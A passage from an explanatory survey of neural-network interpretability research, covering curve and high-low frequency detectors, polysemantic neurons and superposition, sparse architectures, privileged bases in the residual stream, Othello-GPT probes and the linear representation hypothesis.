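InceptionV1 also contains unexpected neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Their discovery counters the objection that curve detectors were to be expected because researchers had already found them in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these neurons in mixed3a, each at its own orientation. They fire even where no object ends, for example where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so they are not simply boundary detectors. Boundary detection is still their main use, and eight of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to the family help detect boundaries.

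Non-negative matrix factorization splits these neurons' incoming weights into a few simple patterns, which helps show how the network builds the neurons. Two weighted combinations of earlier neurons explain most of the structure in the weights. One responds to fine patterns at any angle, and the other to coarse patterns. A high-low frequency detector takes positive input from the first on one side and from the second on the other, and rotating this arrangement gives the rest of the family.

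This result complicates the case for neurons as basic units, because the detectors are individual neurons but the simplest account of their inputs uses two directions, each spread over several neurons. Even where neurons work well as units, researchers sometimes need combinations of neurons to explain them.

The same family shows how reading weights can mislead. Some boundary detectors take positive input from two high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. If an earlier neuron for fine patterns excites one of them with weight 2 and inhibits the other with weight −2, multiplying out the weights gives a total influence of zero on the boundary detector, even though the neuron can strongly affect it when only one of the two is firing. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation for a boundary detector in mixed3b.

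AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) describes visual neurons that partly match such detectors, which neuroscientists were advised to look for in brains. Each neuron's receptive field, the region of the scene that affects it, has two parts that specialise in different spatial frequencies. One part responds to textures and the other only to precisely arranged patterns, such as the mouth and nose on a face. The two sides of an InceptionV1 detector also respond to different frequencies, but neither is as selective as the part that responds to precise patterns.

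### Neurons against random directions

All seven arguments concern neurons that the researchers had already picked out, and they leave open whether neurons are better units than other directions in the same layer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy, who later led the paper on InceptionV1, and his colleagues had questioned whether they are better. They used a network that classified handwritten digits and AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For a chosen neuron, they collected the held-out images that activated it most. They then did the same for random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of the layer's neurons.

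The top images for a random direction seemed to share a property just as often as the top images for a neuron. Szegedy and his colleagues concluded that neurons had no special status and that a layer's meaning lay in the space as a whole. They judged this by eye and gave no count of interpretable directions. Looking only at the top images also favours random directions, because the few images with the highest values along any direction often have similar activation vectors, and such images often look alike. They can share a property even if the direction responds to unrelated things over the rest of its range, which is where the later work on 3b:379 looked for unrelated responses.

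Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions of each image where the activation was above that threshold. They compared these regions with the regions labelled for each concept, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered together. They counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if this ratio, taken over the whole dataset, was above 0.04. This is a low cutoff, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area.

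Bau and colleagues compared neurons with other directions by randomly rotating the axes of a 256-neuron layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotation destroyed no information. If *a* is the activation vector, *W* the next layer's weights and *Q* the rotation, the next layer can use the weights *WQ*ᵀ on the rotated activations and get the same result, because *WQ*ᵀ*Qa* = *Wa*. A network with rotated axes could therefore classify exactly as well, so the neurons' alignment with human concepts must come from something other than the information in the layer.

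The most likely reason that a property such as a curve lines up with a single neuron is the nonlinear function, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of −1 and 2. The ReLU turns these into 0 and 2. Along the slanted directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the same sums have components 1 and −2. Applying the ReLU to those components gives 1 and 0, which corresponds to neuron values of 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 2. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes, and researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis. A threshold on a single neuron can suppress weak evidence for a curve, so training may line up a property with a neuron. This is a reason to look at neurons first, but it does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning.

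Network Dissection is better evidence than the comparison by eye, though it tests a narrower claim. It could recognise only the concepts on its list, so a unit that responded to something else counted as uninterpretable. More importantly, it compared neurons with random directions, so carefully chosen directions could still be more interpretable than the neurons.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues raised a different doubt in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured each neuron's class selectivity by comparing its average activation for the category of image that activated it most with its average for the others, then removed neurons to see how much accuracy fell. Highly selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones, so a neuron that is easy to interpret need not matter much to the network. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks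 trained to memorise randomly assigned labels depended more on single directions than networks that had learned to generalise.

This finding applies less directly to curve detectors. Curves occur in many categories of image, so a perfect curve detector could have a low class selectivity score. Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's effect on particular categories. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that removing one unit hardly affected overall accuracy but considerably reduced accuracy on particular categories.

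### The working definition and the four questions

In this work, a feature is in practice a neuron with a meaning, and sometimes there is more than one reasonable way to describe that meaning. Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, responds to the tops of cups and pans photographed at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues consider it a detector of tilted three-dimensional circles, although it seems at first to detect upward-facing curves, with odd responses at two other angles. They acknowledge that such judgments are partly subjective.

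The curve detectors come close to having one meaning each, at least when they fire strongly. The definition does not extend this to every neuron, and InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Each curve detector has its own weights into later neurons, though neighbouring detectors overlap in what they respond to. To separate one neuron's effect from its family's, a researcher would have to remove it alone and then together with its neighbours.

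The ten neurons provide little evidence about whether neurons can account for the whole network. Cammarata and colleagues argue that a feature visualization and some photographs usually make a neuron family's main function clear at a glance. They may well be right, but a glance provides only two of the seven arguments, and it is least reliable for the weak activations and small weights that took so long to examine in the curve detectors.

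The evidence that other networks contain the same units is stronger for these families than for most. High-low frequency detectors appear as individual neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Curve detectors appear in networks trained on scenes as well as on ImageNet. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also uses synthetic curves to plot tuning curves for features in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, without specifying what they should detect. Its accuracy was, in their word, "abysmal", but it learned curve detectors.

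## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in layer mixed4e) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to check whether these images share a subtle property that people overlook. The resulting pictures contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of such a property. The team did not count a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way as polysemantic, because the images, though very different, all show the same kind of thing. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) conceded that nobody can entirely rule out a deep similarity between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they thought it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped several unrelated features together.

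Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. In the curve circuit, each early neuron stood for one thing, so a researcher could read a positive weight as "a piece of curve here is evidence for the larger curve". But if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight covers all 25 pairs of meanings. If that weight is 2, an activation of 3 in the first neuron adds 6 to the second neuron's sum, whichever of the five meanings caused it. Training may have made the weight positive because one pair, such as wheels and cars, is related. The other 24 pairs get the same weight as a side effect, though weights from other neurons may cancel some of their effects. A researcher cannot tell from this weight alone which pairs matter, and a chain of three such neurons has 125 combinations.

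The car detector in layer mixed4c is evidence against the idea that mixed neurons arise because a network fails to tell two things apart. It fires when there are wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top, and Olah and colleagues considered it pure. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, so it mixes cars and dogs after it has already separated them.

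The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As an invented example, suppose one neuron fires at 1 for spaniels and cars, and another fires at 1 for terriers and cars. A later neuron can detect cars by adding the two activations and subtracting 1, which gives 1 for a car and 0 for either dog. This works as long as things that share neurons rarely appear together, since a photograph of a spaniel beside a terrier would produce the same activations as a photograph of a car.

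### Mixed neurons in language models

Mixed neurons seem to be an even bigger problem in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Elhage and colleagues found that people could quickly and clearly explain only 35% of the neurons in ordinary transformers. Despite a lot of effort, they had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model.

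The label researchers give a unit can depend on which text they search for its top examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, Google's 2018 language model. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, people took objects out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Researchers who searched only one of these sources could have confidently chosen a wrong label.

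The team then tested whether these patterns were real. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a unit's top ten or a random sample. Two annotators agreed that 80% of the top-ten sets had a pattern, compared with only 14% of the random samples. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets from randomly chosen directions. Across the four sources, the average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns.

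Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activation vectors, an effect that may also have favoured random directions in Szegedy's 2013 comparison. Each source also has its own region of the space, so the top sentences differ between sources. The team did find some directions with a stable meaning. Within a single source, for 23% to 30% of pairs of a unit and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose. This held in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce.

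The units in this experiment were the 768 positions in the vector that BERT's last layer outputs for a marker at the start of each sentence, not neurons in an MLP layer. These positions are axes of the residual stream, and the architecture gives those axes no special role, so it is unsurprising that they did no better than random directions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons, though it still gives a strong reason not to label any unit using text from only one source.

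Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, encountered the same problem with MLP neurons. They studied seven openly available language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They defined a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, so they chose features in advance and then looked for where the network represented them. To do this, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the network's activations, and allowed each probe to use only a few neurons. A probe limited to one neuron identifies the neuron that best indicates the property.

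They used these probes to look for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each one, they found many individual neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the compound from phrases containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have labelled it a detector for a few German words.

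The network can still recognise "social security" by adding up several of these neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire for the phrase but otherwise respond to different things. If the phrase activates each of them at 3, their sum is 9, while an unrelated phrase that activates only one of them, at 5, gives a sum of 5. The actual sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. In this case, the direction defined by the sum of the three neurons is a better candidate for a unit than any one of them.

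In the middle layers, the team found neurons that seemed to respond to much more specific things. Some fired almost exclusively on French text, and one fired on the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go. Removing such a neuron made the model noticeably worse at predicting the matching kind of text and hardly affected its predictions on other text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, with about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2%. These experiments are evidence that the neurons respond to specific kinds of text and affect how the model predicts them, although the effect of any one neuron can be small in a large network.

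Even so, Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that these neurons have a single meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, so whether it has one meaning depends on whether those names count as "French". Rare meanings are even harder to rule out. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure for distinguishing the titles of scientific papers from random text. Yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the others were on section headings, which are so rare that a random sample of text contains very few of them.

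### Training networks to have clean neurons

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped to deal with mixed neurons either by "unfolding" a trained network into pure features or by training networks without mixed neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from a trained network's activations, follow the first approach. Elhage and colleagues tried the second by changing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers so that neurons compete.

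The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is an activation function that multiplies each neuron's input by a share calculated with softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and larger numbers get much larger shares. If four neurons receive inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a share of about 0.95 and an activation of about 3.8. If all four receive an input of 1, each gets a share of 0.25 and an activation of 0.25. SoLU therefore mostly preserves a feature on a single neuron and shrinks one spread over many.

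In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. But SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss in performance by adding a normalization step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. They came to believe that the step helped partly by enlarging the spread-out features that SoLU had shrunk. If so, the network still uses those features, in activations so small that researchers are likely to overlook them. The team considered SoLU a net gain because it let them understand more neurons, but warned that it may have made other features harder to find.

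Bricken and colleagues went further and trained models with only one active neuron at a time. Such models cannot represent features as combinations of neurons, so they have no superposition. Their neurons were still polysemantic, and the team used a small calculation to explain why.

Language models are trained to reduce their cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a token is 0 if that probability was 1, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it was 1/2, and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if it was 1/3. Suppose the text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

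If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, it has to guess among three tokens:

¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, A and B when the neuron is on and C and D when it is off:

½ × ln 2 + ½ × ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The mixed neuron has the lower loss, so training favours it. Language models train on this kind of loss, cross-entropy, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic. They noted that other losses, such as squared error, need not favour mixed neurons.

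The result depends on how common the features are. If A made up half of the cases, and B, C and D a sixth each, a neuron for A alone would give a loss of about 0.55, compared with about 0.61 for a neuron for A and B. An on-or-off neuron carries the most information when it fires half the time. Specific features are usually much rarer than that, so a neuron can carry more information by combining several of them. The result also depends on neurons being scarce. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss would be zero and mixing features could not lower it. This suggests trying a layer with very many neurons, of which only a few can be active at once.

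### The return to neurons since 2025

By 2025, most researchers tracing detailed circuits in language models used dictionary latents instead of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this work had dismissed neurons because of an unfair comparison. The usual baseline was the output of the MLP layer, which is the neurons' activations multiplied by another set of weights, so a position in the output is not a neuron. They found that circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layer's output.

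Their main test was subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb and kept the neurons with the largest contributions as a circuit. They then set every other neuron to its average activation and measured how much of the preference survived. They also set only the circuit's neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both checks, which made neuron circuits about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. This result depends partly on a newer method for estimating contributions. With the older method, neurons still lagged somewhat behind latents.

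Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. They could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions by changing the activation of a single neuron.

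These experiments show that neurons have effects of their own and that a few hundred can control a simple behaviour. They provide much less evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The description of one neuron in the group for saying "Austin" is "words ending in 'un'", and a neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. The team also chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions were meaningful, so they are weak evidence about the other 234. A circuit can be small even if its neurons have other meanings, as long as those don't matter for the task. The team acknowledged that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result shows that neurons are a good unit for tracing causes in existing models.

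Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make neurons respond to fewer unrelated things. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. This constraint also makes the axes special, because rotating them would turn most of the zeros into other numbers. In such a model, even a single coordinate of the residual stream can have a meaning.

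The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as closing text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit uses two neurons. One fires on both kinds of opening mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the point where the text should close.

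Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict mistakes. The model closed nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers used their explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen, which is stronger evidence for it than a plausible label.

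The weight-sparse models still contain polysemantic units. Some of the units in the quotation mark circuit have one meaning across ordinary Python code, and others do not. In harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several units that also do other things, though much less than in ordinary models. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights and could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones in weight-sparse models, far more than in an ordinary model.

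Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and allowed only eight of them to be active for each token. The calculation about mixed neurons gives the least reason to expect them in this situation, since there are many neurons for the features of simple stories.

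To measure how interpretable the neurons were, Korznikov and colleagues had another language model describe each neuron from the text that activated it most. That model then used the description to guess which of 20 new examples activated the neuron, when half of them did. Over 100 randomly chosen neurons, the guesses were right 86.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. The guesses were right 60.5% of the time for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well with 1,024 neurons per layer, and 66.7% for an ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer, so most of the gain came from limiting the number of active neurons. They also examined 20 neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

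The circuits were also small. Given the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce almost all of that probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, the team found circuits of at most 50 neurons that did the same, and the median size was 12.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, and mixed neurons appeared. For each neuron in the smaller layer, about 150 neurons in the sparse layer accounted for 80% of its activity. One neuron combined words for body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time. Each mixed neuron's weights were roughly an average of the weights of the neurons it combined. This is good evidence that compressing a layer into fewer neurons can produce polysemantic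 neurons, at least in a model trained on simple stories.

Both kinds of sparse model partly restore the neuron as a unit with one meaning, but only in networks trained for the purpose, not in the language models people already use. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits on activity, all from the same random seed, so their comparisons do not show whether a model with a different starting point would learn the same neurons.

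## Directions in the transformer's residual stream

A transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers, but its layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, which has no neurons. Researchers who study what one layer sends to the next therefore need a different unit, and they have mostly used directions.

### How layers share the stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. The stream starts as a vector that represents the current token. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, computes something from the result, multiplies its output by a second matrix, and adds the product to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

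Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. Elhage and colleagues expected this bottleneck to make the stream unusually hard to interpret.

The individual coordinates of the stream are also arbitrary. Suppose a stream has two coordinates. One layer adds (1, 2) and the next adds (2, 2), so the stream contains (3, 4). A neuron in a third layer has weights of 2 and 1, so its weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10.

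Suppose we rotate all of these vectors with the rule that sends (x, y) to (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y). The two additions become (2.2, 0.4) and (2.8, −0.4), so the stream contains their sum, (5, 0). The neuron's weights become 2 and −1, and its input is still 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10, even though the stream's second coordinate has changed from 4 to 0.

The algebra for the rotated AlexNet layer applies here too, for any number of dimensions, so applying the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's output unchanged. If a researcher found a meaning for the second coordinate, that meaning would reflect how the weights happen to be stored, and the second coordinate of an equivalent model would not have it.

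The nonlinear function in an MLP layer makes the axes of its neurons a privileged basis, but the architecture gives the residual stream no such basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. In that usage, it makes no sense to ask whether a "neuron" of the residual stream is interpretable.

### Coordinates that are special anyway

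The researcher Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This would be unexpected if the axes were arbitrary, because a strong signal should then usually be spread over many of them.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic looked for the cause. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced outliers. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a set of numbers contains many extreme values. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's coordinates were far from a bell curve, but after a random rotation their kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

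One possible cause of the outliers was layer normalization, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it and depends slightly on the axes. The outliers remained when the team removed that dependence. Another possible cause was rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. The team tested this by rotating every matrix in a trained model, and the model's loss hardly changed. This result also confirms the rotation argument in a real network.

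Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed.

The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Adam uses gradients to determine which way to adjust each weight, and it divides each change by the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, along (1, 1). In the rotated axes above, the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam would change only the first weight. Training with Adam therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the finished network's output does not.

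The team tentatively attributed the outlying coordinates to the Adam optimizer but allowed that another mechanism might be responsible. Their rotated models show that a transformer does not need special coordinates, so the outliers look like a side effect of training. They did not investigate what the outlying coordinates represent.

### Finding a direction and testing it

Since the architecture does not single out any directions, researchers have to find them. The best-known method is arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen", as if one direction led from male words to female ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that how well this works depends heavily on the test. GloVe, a widely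 used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

Another way to find a direction is to average the activation vectors for inputs that have a property and subtract the average for inputs that lack it. This difference of means can also pick up other properties that differ between the two groups. Suppose a stream's first coordinate is 1 for French text and 0 for English, and its second is 1 for text about men and 0 otherwise. If 80% of the French examples but only 50% of the English ones are about men, the averages are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.5). The "French" direction is then (1, 0.3), which is partly a direction for men. Using the same sentences in both languages would avoid this.

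Researchers can also train a linear probe to predict a property from a weighted sum of the activations, and take the probe's weights as the direction. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites probes that recover places and dates, and one that separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics. A probe can also rely on a different property that is correlated with the one it was trained to predict.

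To check whether the network uses a direction, researchers change the residual stream along it and observe the effect on the output. In the example with curves and fur, where the activations are (4.6, 2.8), the reading along the curve direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5. Removing the curve means subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which leaves (1.6, −1.2). The curve reading is now 0, and the fur reading along (0.8, −0.6) is still 2. Adding a positive multiple of the curve direction instead, which is a form of steering, raises the curve reading. Both operations leave the fur reading unchanged only because the two directions are perpendicular.

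### The Othello board

A network trained on the board game Othello shows how much the directions researchers find depend on what they look for. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a variant of GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They did not give the network the rules or show it a board.

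Li and colleagues nevertheless found that its activations represented the state of the board, and that they could control the network's predictions by changing this representation. But *Actually Othello GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, a write-up by Neel Nanda, notes that only nonlinear probes had recovered the board. The network seemed to store something important in a form other than directions.

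Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier probes had been trained to tell whether it was black or white. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes were 62% to 75% accurate for black against white, and 99% accurate for "mine" against "yours" in the fourth layer.

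A simplified version shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* along two directions. A linear probe for colour computes *am* + *bt* + *c* and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive.

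The disc is black when *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1, so *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c* must both be positive. Their sum is 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The disc is white in the other two cases, so *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c* must both be negative. Their sum is also 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply *m* by *t*. A linear probe succeeds immediately if it only has to predict *m*.

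Storing discs this way is useful because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so one computation can serve both players. Nanda and colleagues also showed that simple vector arithmetic on these directions controls the network's behaviour, which is evidence that the network uses them.

In Othello-GPT, "black" and "mine" are equally easy to put into words, and both fit the 2020 definition of a feature as a scalar function of the input, but only "mine" had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

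This creates a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. If a researcher finds no direction for a property, a defender can always reply that the researcher tested the wrong property. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all features are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circular representation of days of the week. The weak version is very hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one property is little evidence about the others.

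They recommend that every claim specify the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data. The Othello result meets this standard. Nanda and colleagues replaced a label that had failed with another specific label, and the probe for the new label could also have failed.

### A formal version

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses in which a concept may be represented linearly: the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", may all point the same way; a linear probe may measure the concept; or adding a vector may change the concept without changing others.

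They connected the three by studying the last step of a language model. The model represents the text so far as a vector λ and each possible next word as a vector γ. To score a word, it multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, written λ · γ. The probability of the word is proportional to the exponential of this score, so

log (P(queen) / P(king)) = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

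If γ_queen − γ_king, γ_woman − γ_man and the differences for all other such pairs are positive multiples of one male-to-female direction, then the right-hand side is the dot product of λ with that direction, multiplied by a positive number. The direction that word arithmetic finds is therefore also a linear probe for the concept.

Steering needs a second vector that can be added to λ. To relate it to the first, Park and colleagues had to decide what counts as perpendicular. Training does not settle this, because the same predictions are compatible with different angles. For example, λ = (1, 2) and γ = (3, 1) give a score of 5. Doubling the first coordinate of every γ and halving the first coordinate of every λ changes these to λ = (0.5, 2) and γ = (6, 1), but leaves every score, and so the model's predictions, unchanged. However, the word directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular,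 become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not.

Park and colleagues therefore chose a rule for measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as language and gender can. They estimated this rule, the causal inner product, from the spread of the word vectors across the whole vocabulary. Under it, a concept's probing and steering vectors correspond to each other. The linear representation hypothesis depends on such choices in general. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

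The team tested 27 concepts, 22 of them from the larger analogy test on which GloVe had done badly, in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Their standard was lower than the analogy test's, which requires one exact word to come out nearest. A word pair only had to line up with its concept's direction better than random pairs did. By this standard, 26 of the 27 concepts had a direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

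A French-to-Spanish direction computed from single words also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the male-to-female direction did not. In another test, the researchers gave the model the prompt "Long live the", for which "king" was the most likely next word. As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. These are good tests because the researchers had computed the directions from word lists, not from the passages or prompts.

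The claims about angles are less secure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the significance of the perpendicular directions. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that a rescaling like the one Park and colleagues used can produce perpendicular directions even for concepts that do not vary independently.

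The formal version also covers much less than the 2020 claim. It applies only to the last layer, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address intermediate layers. Their method requires a concept to have two opposite values that can be expressed by pairs of single-token words. A landmark has no opposite, so a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge does not fit the definition. The method in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) is meant to relax this requirement.

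*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, in a simplified mathematical model of language, that directions arise as a by-product of learning the probability of the next word, whatever the network's architecture. According to Lee and colleagues, this proof, too, applies only to the last layer.

### Directions privileged by what they do

The rotation argument rules out special coordinates but not special directions, because if the whole stream rotates, a direction that affects the output in a particular way rotates with it and keeps its effect. Two studies from 2026 look for such directions.

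Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say particular words. For each layer, they estimated how a small change to the residual stream would affect the score of every token in the vocabulary, at that point in the text and later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This method, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives one direction per token. It also works in middle layers, where the proofs about linear representations do not apply.

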